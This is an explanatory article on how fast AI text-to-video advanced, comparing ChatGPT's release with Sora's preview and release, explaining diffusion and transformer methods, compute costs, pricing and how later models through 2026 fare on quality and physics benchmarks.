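# From ChatGPT to text-to-video: how fast AI advanced, and whether society can keep up

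## What happened between ChatGPT and Sora, and how long did it take?

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions in ordinary prose, to the public on 30 November 2022. On 15 February 2024, it showed Sora, a text-to-video model, which produces video clips from written descriptions. OpenAI said Sora could make clips up to a minute long, and the samples looked like camera footage at first glance. Less than a year earlier, the best-known AI video had been a grotesque few seconds of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti.

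OpenAI announced Sora fourteen and a half months after it released ChatGPT. It is not obvious what that interval measures, because a release and an announcement are different kinds of event. Anyone could try ChatGPT on the day it appeared, while almost nobody outside OpenAI could try Sora until December 2024. Many people nonetheless took the interval as proof that AI moves faster than society can absorb.

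### From a chatbot to a plate of spaghetti

OpenAI released ChatGPT in the ordinary sense, although it called the system a "research preview", because it made ChatGPT free and invited readers to try it immediately (OpenAI, 2022). A system is released when the public or paying customers can first use it. A preview comes before that, when the developer only shows sample outputs.

Neither date marks when the technology began to work. OpenAI made ChatGPT by tuning a language model from its GPT-3.5 series for conversation, and it said that model had finished training in early 2022. Most of what impressed people in November had therefore existed inside OpenAI for much of the year. Capability means what an AI system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone is using it, and it usually comes some time before release.

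Adoption, the spread of a technology into real use, depends on the public as much as on the developer, and developers can misjudge it badly. According to an account posted by the software developer Simon Willison (2023), OpenAI employees ran a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and the tool reached a million users within five days.

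OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger language model, to subscribers of the paid ChatGPT Plus plan on 14 March 2023 (Capelouto, 2023, *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that 'surpasses ChatGPT'*). The improvement was large on some tests, such as a simulated bar exam, where OpenAI placed GPT-4 around the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. OpenAI said it had already spent six months adjusting GPT-4's behaviour before the launch, so some form of the model existed by about September 2022, before the public had seen ChatGPT. The three and a half months between the two launches therefore don't measure how long the progress took. Companies can release new systems more or less often for commercial reasons while research continues at the same rate.

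OpenAI also released only part of GPT-4 at launch. Subscribers could send it text immediately, but OpenAI demonstrated image input without making it publicly available.

Google and Meta both showed short text-to-video clips in 2022 but did not release the systems. In March 2023 a research division of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba released ModelScope, an open-source system that anyone could run on the right hardware, either their own or rented for a small fee. Gizmodo described its two-second clips as "occasionally awkward and often insane". On 23 March, according to Know Your Meme's *AI Will Smith Eating Spaghetti*, a Reddit user posted the results of typing "Will Smith eating spaghetti" into ModelScope. A distorted Smith scoops noodles towards his mouth and bites at them out of his hands. Vice called it a "nightmare stop-motion video".

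That clip later became the standard "before" picture in stories about Sora. The comparison makes the improvement look larger than it was, because ModelScope was a fairly basic free system, the user was an amateur, and the video spread because it was so bad. Better work existed that same week. On 20 March the New York start-up Runway announced Gen-2, which made silent clips of about three seconds for people on a waiting list. A reporter asked for drone footage of a desert and within minutes got a slightly distorted but recognisable clip of brown dunes under a low sun, according to Gulf News' *Generate videos with nothing but words with Gen-2*. Gen-2 still had trouble with walking legs and moving objects, and Runway's chief executive said that in a car chase "sometimes the cars might fly away".

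By 6 June 2023, anyone could use Gen-2 in a browser or an iPhone app (The Decoder, 2023). *Runway's Powerful Gen-2 Text-to-Video Tool Now Available to Everyone for Free*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a test in which the free allowance covered fifteen four-second clips, which had no sound and often very little movement. Many of them impressed the tester, but he found the tool very inconsistent, as it did well with robots drinking beer and poorly with human faces. The public could therefore make limited AI video from text eight months before OpenAI announced Sora.

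Google came next, previewing Lumiere in January 2024. *Lumiere* (2024) describes a system that generates a whole five-second clip at low resolution and then sharpens it. In *Google unveils phenomenal new Lumiere video creation AI*, New Atlas compared the results with the spaghetti video of ten months before and called the rate of progress "jaw-dropping". PetaPixel noted in *Google’s New AI Video Generator Looks Incredible* (2024) that Google had not said whether it would ever offer the tool to users. Three weeks later, OpenAI's much more striking preview of Sora overshadowed Lumiere.

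### The Sora preview

OpenAI claimed on its announcement page, *Sora*, that the model could generate videos up to a minute long while maintaining visual quality and following the user's prompt. It could show several characters in a scene, keep them looking the same from shot to shot, animate a still photograph, and extend an existing video. The samples included a woman walking down a neon-lit Tokyo street, woolly mammoths in snow, and invented "historical footage" of the California gold rush.

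The same page listed Sora's acknowledged weaknesses. Sora might get the physics of a complex scene wrong. It might also fail at cause and effect, for example by showing a person biting a cookie without leaving a bite mark. It could mix up left and right, and it had difficulty following precise instructions about events over time, such as a particular camera path.

OpenAI gave access to Sora only to "red teamers", outside specialists in subjects such as misinformation and bias who try to provoke harmful output from a system before its public release, and to a number of artists, designers and filmmakers. Everyone else could see only the clips that OpenAI chose to post. OpenAI said that Sora had generated all of them directly, "without modification". There is no reason to doubt this, but OpenAI could still have picked the best of many attempts.

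Scientific American's *Everything to Know About OpenAI’s New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora* warned that many of the samples had likely been cherry-picked, and still found faults in them. In the Tokyo video, a necklace comes and goes, and the woman's jacket grows longer between shots. In other clips, people and furniture vanish or multiply. On the first day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to answer the suspicion of cherry-picking by inviting strangers on social media to suggest prompts and posting the results (Hetzner, 2024, *AI just took another huge step*). This was useful because OpenAI could hardly have prepared for prompts it had not seen. But the company still ran the model itself, and outsiders could not tell how many suggestions it had passed over or how many attempts it had made for each posted clip.

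Even if only one clip in a hundred came out as well as the Tokyo street, the selected samples are enough to establish that the capability existed, and nothing on public view a year earlier came close. But we can't tell from them how often an ordinary user with an ordinary request would get something usable, and that reliability is what matters for most practical purposes, including most of the harmful ones.

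Sora surprised even researchers who work on generative models. Seven months earlier, Jeong Joon Park, who works on three-dimensional generative models at the University of Michigan, had told Scientific American that photorealistic video from text alone was far off and would need a major technological leap. After Sora, he said he "didn't expect video generators to improve this fast". Ruslan Salakhutdinov of Carnegie Mellon University, who had built video generators himself, was "a bit surprised". Both added that the method was not new and that OpenAI had mostly applied it at a larger scale. Their surprise is better evidence of rapid progress than general press coverage, although they too were judging from the posted clips.

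The general press was less restrained. New Atlas, in *OpenAI Sora* (2024), wrote that AI video had been "a complete joke less than a year ago". It thought the systems were improving faster than any other technology ever had, but admitted having no idea whether this progress was near its peak or just starting. In *Fortune*, Robison (2024), in *OpenAI just shifted the generative AI battle to Hollywood*, noted that ChatGPT had appeared "only 14 months ago" and called the pace exponential. She quoted Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, who said that anyone expecting a slowdown was "now seeing daily examples of exactly the opposite". Hetzner, in the same magazine, measured progress from the spaghetti clip and put the interval at eleven months.

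Robison also wrote, incorrectly, that OpenAI had "released a new product" that Thursday. Near the end of her article, she described the videos as a limited, hand-picked exhibit. The mistake was small and easy to make, but the phrase "a minute of video in about a year" depends on it.

### What customers got in December

For the next ten months Sora had almost no users. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), the safety document that accompanied the release, reports that a little over 300 early-access users in more than 60 countries made about 500,000 requests over nine months. Red teamers in nine countries tested over 15,000 generations between September and December. Access widened unexpectedly only once, in November 2024, when a group of early testers put up a page that let anyone generate clips, protesting that OpenAI was using artists as unpaid labour. Digital Trends reported that the page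 stayed up for about three hours.

OpenAI released Sora on 9 December 2024. Users could make clips of up to 20 seconds, a third of the length the company had claimed in February. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) and the system card both give this limit, and Fortune (2024) reported it a week later. Clips of that length required the $200-a-month Pro plan. The $20 Plus plan had a five-second limit, according to BGR's *OpenAI Finally Releases AI Video Generator Sora To The Public*. Users had to be adults, and the service was not available in the United Kingdom, Switzerland or the European Economic Area.

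The February claim could still have been true despite the cap. Long clips cost more to generate, and OpenAI said it was still working to make the technology affordable for everyone. Subscribers also got a new version of the model, Sora Turbo, which was much faster than the preview version. But OpenAI conceded that Turbo still "often generates unrealistic physics" and struggled with complex actions over long durations.

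People outside the testing programme could now try Sora themselves, which they couldn't do in February. In *Sora*, Willison (2024) describes asking for a pelican riding a bicycle along a coastal path. Halfway through the clip, the pelican morphed to ride the other way. He didn't much mind, since he thought the product was built for editing and remixing clips. In *OpenAI’s Sora doesn’t feel like the game-changer it was supposed to be*, the Digital Trends reviewer was unimpressed and reported that more and more early users felt the same. These first impressions from launch week are thin evidence about the model's quality.

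### Three ways to count

The sequence is below, with the days since ChatGPT's release.

| Date | System | What happened | Days since ChatGPT | Longest clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Release, free | 0 | none (text) |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | Release of text version to subscribers | 104 | none (text) |
| March 2023 | ModelScope | Release, open source | about 110 | 2 seconds |
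| 20 March 2023 | Runway Gen-2 | Waiting list opens | 110 | about 3 seconds |
| 6 June 2023 | Runway Gen-2 | Open to everyone by this date | 188 | 4 seconds |
| Late January 2024 | Google Lumiere | Preview | about 420 | 5 seconds |
| 15 February 2024 | Sora | Preview | 442 | 60 seconds (OpenAI's claim) |
| 9 December 2024 | Sora Turbo | Release to subscribers | 740 | 20 seconds |

The popular figure of 442 days runs from ChatGPT's release to Sora's preview, when the public could see Sora's videos but not use the system. Counting from release to release gives 740 days, just over two years. The gap between the underlying capabilities was also about two years, since GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022 and Sora existed by February 2024 at the latest. That last figure is rough because OpenAI has not published when Sora first worked.

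The jump in video length likewise looks smaller when the comparison is between systems the public could use. Sora's sixty-second clips were twelve times as long as the five-second clips Lumiere had shown about three weeks earlier. But both were previews, from two companies working in parallel, so the three weeks separate their announcements, not their research. Among publicly available systems, the longest clip went from four seconds with Gen-2 to twenty with Sora in 552 days, and Plus subscribers got only five seconds, one more than Gen-2 offered. Length made the headlines, but it is a crude measure, since a five-second clip from December 2024 could be far better than a four-second clip from June 2023.

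Two years from the training of GPT-3.5 to photorealistic video may still be very quick by the standards of other technologies, or of AI's own past, and it was quicker than at least one specialist had predicted. People drew two conclusions from the events of February 2024: that AI had progressed unusually fast, and that society could not keep up. The first is about capability, and testing systems over several years can settle it. The second depends on how quickly people adopt new systems after release, and on how long laws, institutions and ordinary habits then take to adjust.

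## Was video the next step after chat, or a separate line of research?

Researchers were making video from text before OpenAI released ChatGPT, although people who cite ChatGPT and Sora as evidence of AI's speed usually treat Sora, which came fourteen months after ChatGPT, as the next step. Between April and October 2022, teams at Google, Meta and Tsinghua University in Beijing published papers on five text-to-video systems. Google and Meta kept their systems private, so few people outside the field had reason to notice.

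### Text-to-video before ChatGPT

Text-to-video research was already five years old in 2022. In *Make-A-Video*, Singer, Polyak and colleagues at Meta (2022) trace it to a 2017 system called Sync-DRAW. They say early systems mostly handled simple subjects, such as moving digits or particular human actions. They attribute the slow progress to a shortage of captioned video to train on and the large amount of data in each video.

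Much of the progress in 2022 came from diffusion models, which researchers had already used to make images. To train one, a developer takes a real picture or clip, *x*, and mixes it with random noise, *ε*:

*z* = *αx* + *σε*

The weights *α* and *σ* vary across training examples, so some mixtures are nearly all picture and others nearly all noise. The network receives the mixture *z* and estimates the noise in it, and training reduces the squared error of that estimate. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time.

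The prompt affects the result because a language model turns it into numbers that the network also receives. Many systems then strengthen the prompt's influence by estimating the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and pushing the estimate further in the direction of the difference.

In April 2022, Ho, Salimans and colleagues at Google applied this method to video in *Video Diffusion Models*. They used a U-Net, the usual network for images, which shrinks a picture in stages and then enlarges it. They added layers that pass information between frames. The first model made 16 frames of 64 by 64 pixels, about the size of a desktop icon. A second model increased the number of frames to 64 and the resolution to 128 by 128. At 24 frames a second, that is under three seconds of video.

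They had 10 million captioned videos, and still images also helped a lot. When they added eight separate images to each training clip, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real video fell from 202 to 58.

*CogVideo* (Hong, Ding and colleagues, submitted 29 May 2022) describes a video generator built on transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, with no diffusion model. It generates video as a series of tokens, much as a chatbot generates text. According to *FETV* (2023), a later benchmark for text-to-video models, one transformer first generates a few key frames in order, and a second fills in the frames between them. CogVideo has 9.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and 6 billion of them came from an existing image generator. Its developers trained it on 5.4 million captioned videos at 160 by 160 pixels.

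Of the five teams, only Hong and colleagues made their code and model public. To run the model, the FETV researchers needed about 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a single high-end card can supply.

Meta's Make-A-Video followed in September and was trained without captioned video. Singer and colleagues used 2.3 billion captioned images to teach the system what things look like and what people call them, then about 20 million videos to teach it how things move. The system generates 16 frames of 64 by 64 pixels, adds frames in between to reach 76, and enlarges the result to 768 by 768.

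On 5 October, another Google team posted *Imagen Video* (Ho, Chan and colleagues, 2022), which describes a chain of seven diffusion models with 11.6 billion parameters in total. The first model makes 16 frames of 40 by 24 pixels at three frames a second, according to Google Research's *Imagen Video* page. The other six add frames and detail to produce a 5.3-second clip of 128 frames at 1280 by 768 pixels, with 8,192 times as many pixels in total as the first model's output.

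| Published | System | Developer | Method | Frames and resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Video Diffusion Models | Google | Diffusion model with a U-Net | 64 frames at 128 × 128, about 2.7 seconds |
| May 2022 | CogVideo | Tsinghua University | Transformer generating tokens, key frames first | Trained on 160 × 160 clips |
| September 2022 | Make-A-Video | Meta | Diffusion-based image generator with added motion layers | 76 frames at 768 × 768, about 3 seconds if played at 24 frames a second |
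| October 2022 | Imagen Video | Google | Chain of seven diffusion models | 128 frames at 1280 × 768, 5.3 seconds |
| October 2022 | Phenaki | Google | Transformer filling in many tokens at once | 11 frames at a time at 128 × 128, chained into minutes |

### Did Phenaki really make videos lasting minutes?

In *Phenaki*, Villegas, Moraldo and colleagues (2022) claimed to generate videos that lasted minutes, sixteen months before OpenAI claimed one minute for Sora. They first posted the work as an anonymous conference submission on the day Meta showed Make-A-Video, according to The Decoder's *Phenaki*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, shared a Phenaki clip on 2 November, PetaPixel reported in *Google Shows Off Longer and More Coherent AI-Generated Videos* (2022). ChatGPT came out four weeks later.

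The claim is literally true. Google Research's *Phenaki* page includes a video that lasts two minutes and 28 seconds. It begins with a motorcycle ride through a busy street and passes through some woods to a backyard, where a robot dances the tango. But to make it, the researchers needed 19 prompts in sequence and a separate system to sharpen the picture.

Villegas and colleagues trained Phenaki on 1.4-second clips at eight frames a second. It generates 11 frames of 128 by 128 pixels at a time, starting with every token blank and filling them in over 12 to 48 rounds. To continue the video, it keeps the last few frames, typically five, and generates what comes next from the same prompt or a new one. It can repeat this indefinitely. *BioVid* (2026), a later paper on video length, also attributes Phenaki's long videos to this chaining of prompts and segments.

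Five frames at that speed cover about 0.6 seconds, so if the motorcycle left the picture for a few seconds, Phenaki had no record of what it had looked like. When the prompt changed from a teddy bear to a panda, the bear morphed into the panda. OpenAI claimed that Sora could do something harder and generate a minute of video in a single sample, with people and objects that could leave the frame and come back looking the same. Phenaki's videos were long but lacked that coherence. Even so, Google had publicly shown minutes of AI video before ChatGPT existed.

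The Phenaki team did not release its model, code or data. It wrote that the system's videos could not generally pass for real ones yet, though selected samples might "even today", and it worried about fakes of people who had not consented. Ho and colleagues had withheld their April model for similar reasons, citing fake content, harassment and misinformation. The public discovered AI video late partly because the people who built it chose to withhold their models.

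### How Sora works, as far as OpenAI has said

OpenAI published a technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), on the day it previewed Sora. The report outlines the method.

OpenAI trained Sora entirely on compressed versions of videos, called latent codes. One network shrinks a video in both space and time into a latent code, a much smaller grid of numbers, and a second network can rebuild the video from it. Blattmann, Rombach and colleagues had already made text-to-video clips with a latent diffusion model in *Align your Latents* (2023), which OpenAI cites.

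The system then cuts the code into spacetime patches, each covering a small area of the picture for a short time. The patches do the job that tokens do in a chatbot. A still image is a video with one frame, so the same network can also train on images. A longer or wider clip has more patches, so OpenAI could train on videos in their original shapes. When it cropped its training videos to squares, as developers commonly did, the model sometimes made clips with the subject half out of the picture.

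To generate a video, Sora starts with a grid of random patches that matches the clip's size and shape, and a diffusion transformer removes the noise. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, December 2022) introduced this type of network for still images. Peebles and Xie took a diffusion model that worked on latent codes, replaced its U-Net with a transformer, and compared versions that used different amounts of computation. The versions that used more, because the network was larger or because it cut the image into more tokens, consistently made better images. Developers of language models had already found that transformers improve as they grow, and this was evidence that image generators built on transformers do too. Peebles later co-wrote the Sora report.

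In the last step, the decoder network turns the finished code back into pixels.

OpenAI also dealt with the shortage of captions that had held back the 2022 teams. It trained a model to write detailed captions and used it on every video in the training set. OpenAI had used the same recaptioning technique for its image generator, DALL·E 3. Users write shorter prompts than these captions, so a GPT language model expands their prompts into long, detailed ones before Sora receives them.

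The report compares samples made with a base level of training compute, four times that level, and 32 times that level. The prompt and starting noise are the same each time, and OpenAI says the quality improves "markedly". This is weak evidence on its own, because OpenAI chose the samples and gave no scores. It also didn't disclose the base level, so outsiders can't work out how much compute the 32-fold version used or how much further quality might improve. But the trend matches Peebles and Xie's published measurements for images.

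OpenAI says the report omits "model and implementation details". It does not give the parameter count, the sources of the training videos, the total computation, or how far the first network compresses a video. Other developers could copy the general design but not the model. They did adopt the design. *Generative Models* (2026), an overview of the field, lists diffusion transformers among the field's dominant types of network and says nearly all large image and video generators now work on latent codes.

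### Why a longer clip costs so much more

A transformer with full attention compares every token with every other token. This helps keep a character's face the same throughout a clip, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens.

OpenAI has not published Sora's compression, so assume that compression and patching together shrink a clip fourfold in time and sixteenfold along each side. Five seconds at 24 frames a second is 120 frames, which become 30 steps in time. A picture of 1280 by 720 pixels becomes a grid of 80 by 45. The clip therefore has

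30 × 80 × 45 = 108,000 tokens

and a minute of video has

360 × 80 × 45 = 1,296,000 tokens.

The one-minute video has twelve times as many tokens as the five-second clip, so full attention requires 12², or 144, times as much computation. The system repeats this computation at every step of noise removal.

The figure of 144 does not depend on the assumed compression. Phenaki's published method shrinks a clip about twofold in time and eightfold along each side, which would give 864,000 tokens for the same five seconds, eight times as many as the assumed compression gives. A minute would still need 144 times as much computation for attention as five seconds. Total computation rises by less, because other parts of a transformer process each token separately and need only twelve times as much.

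Ho and colleagues avoided much of this computation in April 2022 by splitting attention into two stages. Each point first draws on information from the rest of its frame, then from the same point in the other frames. In the example above, this cuts the comparisons for a five-second clip about thirtyfold, and a one-minute clip then needs about 13 times as many as a five-second one. The drawback is that a moving object is usually at a different point in each frame, so information about it has to pass between frames indirectly. OpenAI has not said whether Sora splits attention this way or compares every point with every other point in the clip. If it makes all those comparisons, the 20-second limit at Sora's release cut the attention computation for the longest clip to a ninth of what a one-minute clip would have needed.

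At the end of 2025, *HiStream* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) still described this quadratic growth in computation as the bottleneck in high-resolution video. It reports a speed-up of more than a hundredfold from generating at low resolution first, working through the video in chunks, and using fewer steps for the later chunks. Imagen Video had already started at low resolution, and Phenaki had worked in chunks.

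### One advance or two?

The dates are the best argument that chat and video were separate lines of research. The model behind ChatGPT finished training at about the time Google published *Video Diffusion Models*. None of the five teams could have built on ChatGPT, which did not exist yet. When Google announced Imagen Video, VentureBeat's *Google AI generator takes on Meta as text-to-video trend ramps up* already called text-to-video a trend. Peebles and Xie posted their paper within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so they had almost certainly done most of the work before it. DeepLearning.AI's *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* points out that transformers for video, diffusion models for video and diffusion transformers for images had all appeared before Sora, which was an early combination of them.

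However, the two lines of research have much in common. Hong and colleagues introduced CogVideo as a successor to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and to the image generators that followed it. Ho and colleagues used the language model BERT to process captions in their April system. The Imagen Video team used a larger one, T5-XXL, and found it critical for getting clips that matched the prompt. OpenAI says it took inspiration for Sora from large language models, and it used one to expand users' prompts. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, an interview about Sora's successor, the developers also compare the two fields, calling their progress a "GPT-3.5 moment for video".

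ChatGPT's success also drew a great deal of investment into generative AI, and training a large video model is expensive. Without that investment, Sora might have come later or been smaller. It's hard to say by how much, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed what Sora cost or when the work began.

Most of what chat and video share is older than ChatGPT, though. Researchers published the transformer in 2017, and BERT, T5 and GPT-3 had all appeared by 2020. Chat and video both grew out of that work and benefited from the discovery that larger transformers do better. Apart from the money, chat's clearest contribution to video after November 2022 was a language model that rewrote prompts, which was useful but did not make photorealistic video possible. So I would call them two branches of the same research. Video would probably have improved a good deal by 2024 even if OpenAI had never released a chatbot.

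Video looked like the next step after chat because companies released chat to the public first. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to everyone while Google and Meta were keeping their video systems private. Most people therefore saw chat before they saw good video, and assumed the gap between the two was how long AI had taken to advance from one to the other.

A fairer starting point for video is April 2022, 22 months before the Sora preview. The number of pixels in a clip is a rough measure of progress over that time. Google's April system made clips of about one million pixels, and Imagen Video reached 126 million six months later. A minute of Sora at its highest resolution would contain about three billion, assuming 24 frames a second. By this measure, video grew 120-fold in the six months to October 2022 and about 24-fold in the next sixteen, so the faster growth came before ChatGPT. But pixel count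 doesn't measure quality. Imagen Video made a tiny clip first, and further models filled in nearly all of the final pixels. Pixel count also leaves out Sora's bigger improvement, which was in keeping a scene consistent.

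## How far has text-to-video come since Sora?

Since the Sora preview, developers have added sound to AI video and given users much more control over it, but most clips are still well under a minute. Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026) gives a 15-second limit for a model that Google made generally available on 5 November 2026, almost 33 months after OpenAI claimed that Sora could generate videos up to a minute long. Models have also become much better at following prompts, but only slightly better at producing motion that obeys the laws of mechanics.

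### What changed from model to model

| Date | System | Longest single clip | Sound | Price of a minute | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sora preview (OpenAI) | 60 seconds, claimed | No | Not on sale | Long, coherent scenes |
| June 2024 | Kling (Kuaishou), Dream Machine (Luma Labs) | – | No | – | Public access six months before Sora's release |
| May 2025 | Veo 3 (Google) | 8 seconds | Yes | $24 (Veo 3.1) | Speech and sound effects |
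| July 2025 | LTX Video update (Lightricks) | Over 60 seconds | No | Free to download | A minute from an open-source model |
| September 2025 | Sora 2 (OpenAI) | 25 seconds | Yes | $6 | Users could put themselves in a scene |
| February 2026 | Seedance 2.0 (ByteDance) | 15 seconds | Yes | About $9 | Several shots in one pass |
| July 2026 | Seedance 2.5 (ByteDance) | 30 seconds, or 3 minutes in a beta mode | Yes | – | 4K, edits to part of a scene |
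| November 2026 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (Google) | 15 seconds | Yes | $4.20 at 720p | Edits to full 15-second clips by follow-up prompt |

A dash means there is no comparable figure. The prices for Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 come from Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* as of June 2026, and the price for Seedance 2.0 comes from the same company's *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* as of August.

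Sound was the clearest advance. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said Veo 3 took AI video out of its silent-film era. By November 2026, *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (Sutter, 2026) was calling built-in sound "table stakes". The German company Black Forest Labs claims its FLUX 3 Video model can match lip movements to dialogue in more than 14 languages, according to The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs makes FLUX 3 Video generally available*.

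Resolution has risen too, from 1080p for the first Sora to 4K for several later models, but it has become a poor guide to quality. Google's customers can draft a clip at 360p or 720p and enlarge only the best take. In June 2026, Seedance 2.0 was tied for first in Artificial Analysis' ranking with 720p video, ahead of rivals with 1080p video.

Developers have worked on consistency in two main ways. Seedance 2.0 generates a sequence of shots together, so it doesn't have to match separately made clips, as *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* explains. Many systems also accept reference material. MiniMax H3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, accepts up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips with one prompt (The Decoder, *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model*). Google says its own model keeps faces, clothing and the text on packaging the same as the camera moves. This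 is a sales claim about the details advertisers would notice first.

### When could the public make a full minute?

The best candidate is July 2025, 17 months after the Sora preview, when Lightricks updated LTX Video to generate videos longer than 60 seconds. LTX was open source, so people outside the company could run it.

Whether this counts depends on whether "generate" includes extending a clip. Several earlier tools already let users extend a clip by generating a continuation, much as Google's researchers had done with Phenaki in 2022, so a patient user could have assembled a one-minute video sooner. LTX also seems to have reached one minute by extending a clip, whereas OpenAI said Sora could produce a minute of video in a single sample. If only a single sample counts, the public may have had to wait until Seedance 2.5 and its three-minute beta mode, 29 months after Sora's preview. Utopai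 Studios, which makes AI filmmaking software, also claims up to three minutes of continuous video.

Like OpenAI, Google previewed more than it sold. In May 2024, it said its first Veo model could make clips longer than a minute, but a year later Veo 3 clips were limited to eight seconds. Sutter puts the normal clip length in November 2026 at 15 to 30 seconds.

Long clips take a lot of computation, which is one likely reason clip length has stalled. Limited demand is probably another. Editors build most advertisements and films out of short shots, and Google says 15 seconds is enough for a complete ad, so customers may have had better uses for the computing power.

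### Has it become cheaper?

Generating video with Google's models seems to have become cheaper. In June 2026, Google charged $24 for a minute of video from Veo 3.1. Gemini Omni Flash cost $6 a minute in August, and its November version costs $4.20. Part of the fall may come from lower resolution, because the $4.20 price is for 720p video, while the two earlier prices, from Artificial Analysis, are for 1080p. Google had also been selling a lighter version, Veo 3.1 Lite, for $4.80 a minute since March.

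Some prices have gone up. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, a ranking of models that anyone can download, lists LTX-2.5 Pro at $10.20 a minute through its developer's service and the older LTX-2.3 Pro at $4.80. More expensive models do not reliably make better videos. In June, OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro cost $30 a minute and ranked slightly below Sora 2, which cost $6 a minute.

People with suitable hardware can avoid these charges by running an open model themselves. MiniMax H3 is the strongest open model, but the downloadable version is limited to 768p, and its licence allows commercial use only by companies with less than $20 million in revenue.

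### How do researchers judge quality?

Researchers have long used a measure called Fréchet video distance, which compares a set of generated clips with a set of real ones. A network trained to recognise actions turns each clip into a list of numbers. For each set, researchers calculate the mean of those lists, *μ*, and their covariance, *Σ*, which records how the numbers vary together. With *r* for real and *g* for generated, the distance is

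|*μ*ᵣ − *μ*₉|² + Tr(*Σ*ᵣ + *Σ*₉ − 2(*Σ*ᵣ*Σ*₉)^½)

where the subscript 9 stands for *g*, and Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. Lower is better. Ho and colleagues used this measure on their 2022 model. It works well for comparing two versions of a model against the same real footage. However, it can't grade a single clip or check the clip against its prompt, and it misses any error that the network does not register.

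VBench, a set of tests from 2024, automatically scores separate aspects of video quality, such as smooth motion, a consistent subject and a match with the prompt. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *PVBench* that a video can seriously violate physics and still do well on such tests if it looks clear and matches the text. A later version, VBench-2.0, added physics, but tests it mostly by having an AI model answer questions about the clip.

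Artificial Analysis asks people instead. They see two videos made from the same prompt, without the models' names, and choose one. The company converts their choices into Elo ratings, a system that chess federations also use. On the usual Elo scale, the probability that a viewer prefers model A to model B is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

where *R* is each model's rating. In June 2026 Seedance 2.0 had 1,211 points and Sora 2, in ninth place, had 1,080. The formula gives Seedance a 68% chance of winning, so viewers would still have preferred Sora 2 about one time in three. "Ninth place" makes the gap sound larger than that.

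Elo ratings depend on which models are compared and who votes, so a score from one list means little on another. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, the company now uses private evaluators it has vetted and counts older public votes only for silent video. Votes also don't capture errors that viewers overlook or forgive.

Human ratings and automatic tests can give sharply different results. Voters on Artificial Analysis ranked MiniMax H3 second for text-to-video around its release, but it came last of six models on Chen and colleagues' automatic measures of picture quality and smoothness.

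### Do the videos obey physics?

In May 2025, *T2VPhysBench* reported tests of ten systems on 12 physical laws. Every system averaged below 0.60 out of 1 on every law. Alibaba's Wan 2.1 had the best average on Newton's laws, 0.56, and the worst system averaged 0.19. The systems did even worse on conservation laws, such as those for energy and momentum. More detailed prompts did not eliminate the errors.

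Newer models are better, but it is hard to say by how much. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) describes recent systems, including Sora 2 and Veo 3, as "markedly improved" over the first Sora and others of its generation. It does not give scores for the old and new models on the same test.

The *PVBench* results, from October 2026, allow a better comparison because they cover both Wan 2.1 and Seedance 2.5. Chen and colleagues wrote 600 prompts and had each model generate a ten-second clip from each. Where they could, they used specialised vision models to measure properties such as an object's size, position and speed, and checked the measurements against physical laws. They used an AI judge for most of the rest. The maximum score is 100.

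| What the test covers | Wan 2.1 | Seedance 2.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the prompt | 64.8 | 92.2 | +27.4 |
| Behaviour, cause and effect | 43.7 | 83.3 | +39.6 |
| Picture quality and smoothness | 63.4 | 68.4 | +5.0 |
| Geometry and space | 50.6 | 52.2 | +1.6 |
| Materials, light and heat | 16.4 | 47.2 | +30.8 |
| Motion and object persistence | 55.3 | 55.6 | +0.3 |
| Mechanics and conservation laws | 24.8 | 30.0 | +5.2 |

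In a little over a year, the leading model became very good at following prompts, but its handling of mechanics barely changed. The researchers chose the thresholds that turn measurements into scores, so a score of 30 doesn't mean that 30% of the clips were correct. The test also omits Google's and OpenAI's models. But the researchers compared the physics scores with ratings from ten people per clip and found a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

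AI judges did much worse at this. When Chen and colleagues had one rate the same physical properties directly, it gave full marks 73.7% of the time, and its correlation with human ratings was only 0.14. The prompt-following and behaviour scores rely heavily on such a judge, so Seedance's 92 may be too high. *PhyMetric* (Meng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges could assess physics when asked specific questions about a scene, but did no better than chance when asked one general question about plausibility instead.

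The developers admit similar faults. Runway said in late 2025 that its Gen-4.5 model sometimes showed a door opening before anyone pushed the handle, or lost an object that had been briefly hidden. The model also had a "success bias" that made badly aimed shots go in anyway (The Decoder's *Runway's Gen-4.5 edges past Google and OpenAI in text-to-video benchmark*). Google says Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash still has trouble with fast sports and complex physics. None of the 2026 results overturns the 2025 finding that these systems are bad at mechanics.

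### Was the first Sora a "GPT-1 moment"?

In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI called the original Sora model from February 2024 "the GPT‑1 moment for video", meaning the point at which AI video first showed real promise. It thought Sora 2 might be the "GPT‑3.5 moment". As evidence, the company said that a missed basketball shot now rebounded off the backboard, whereas in earlier models the ball might jump to the hoop.

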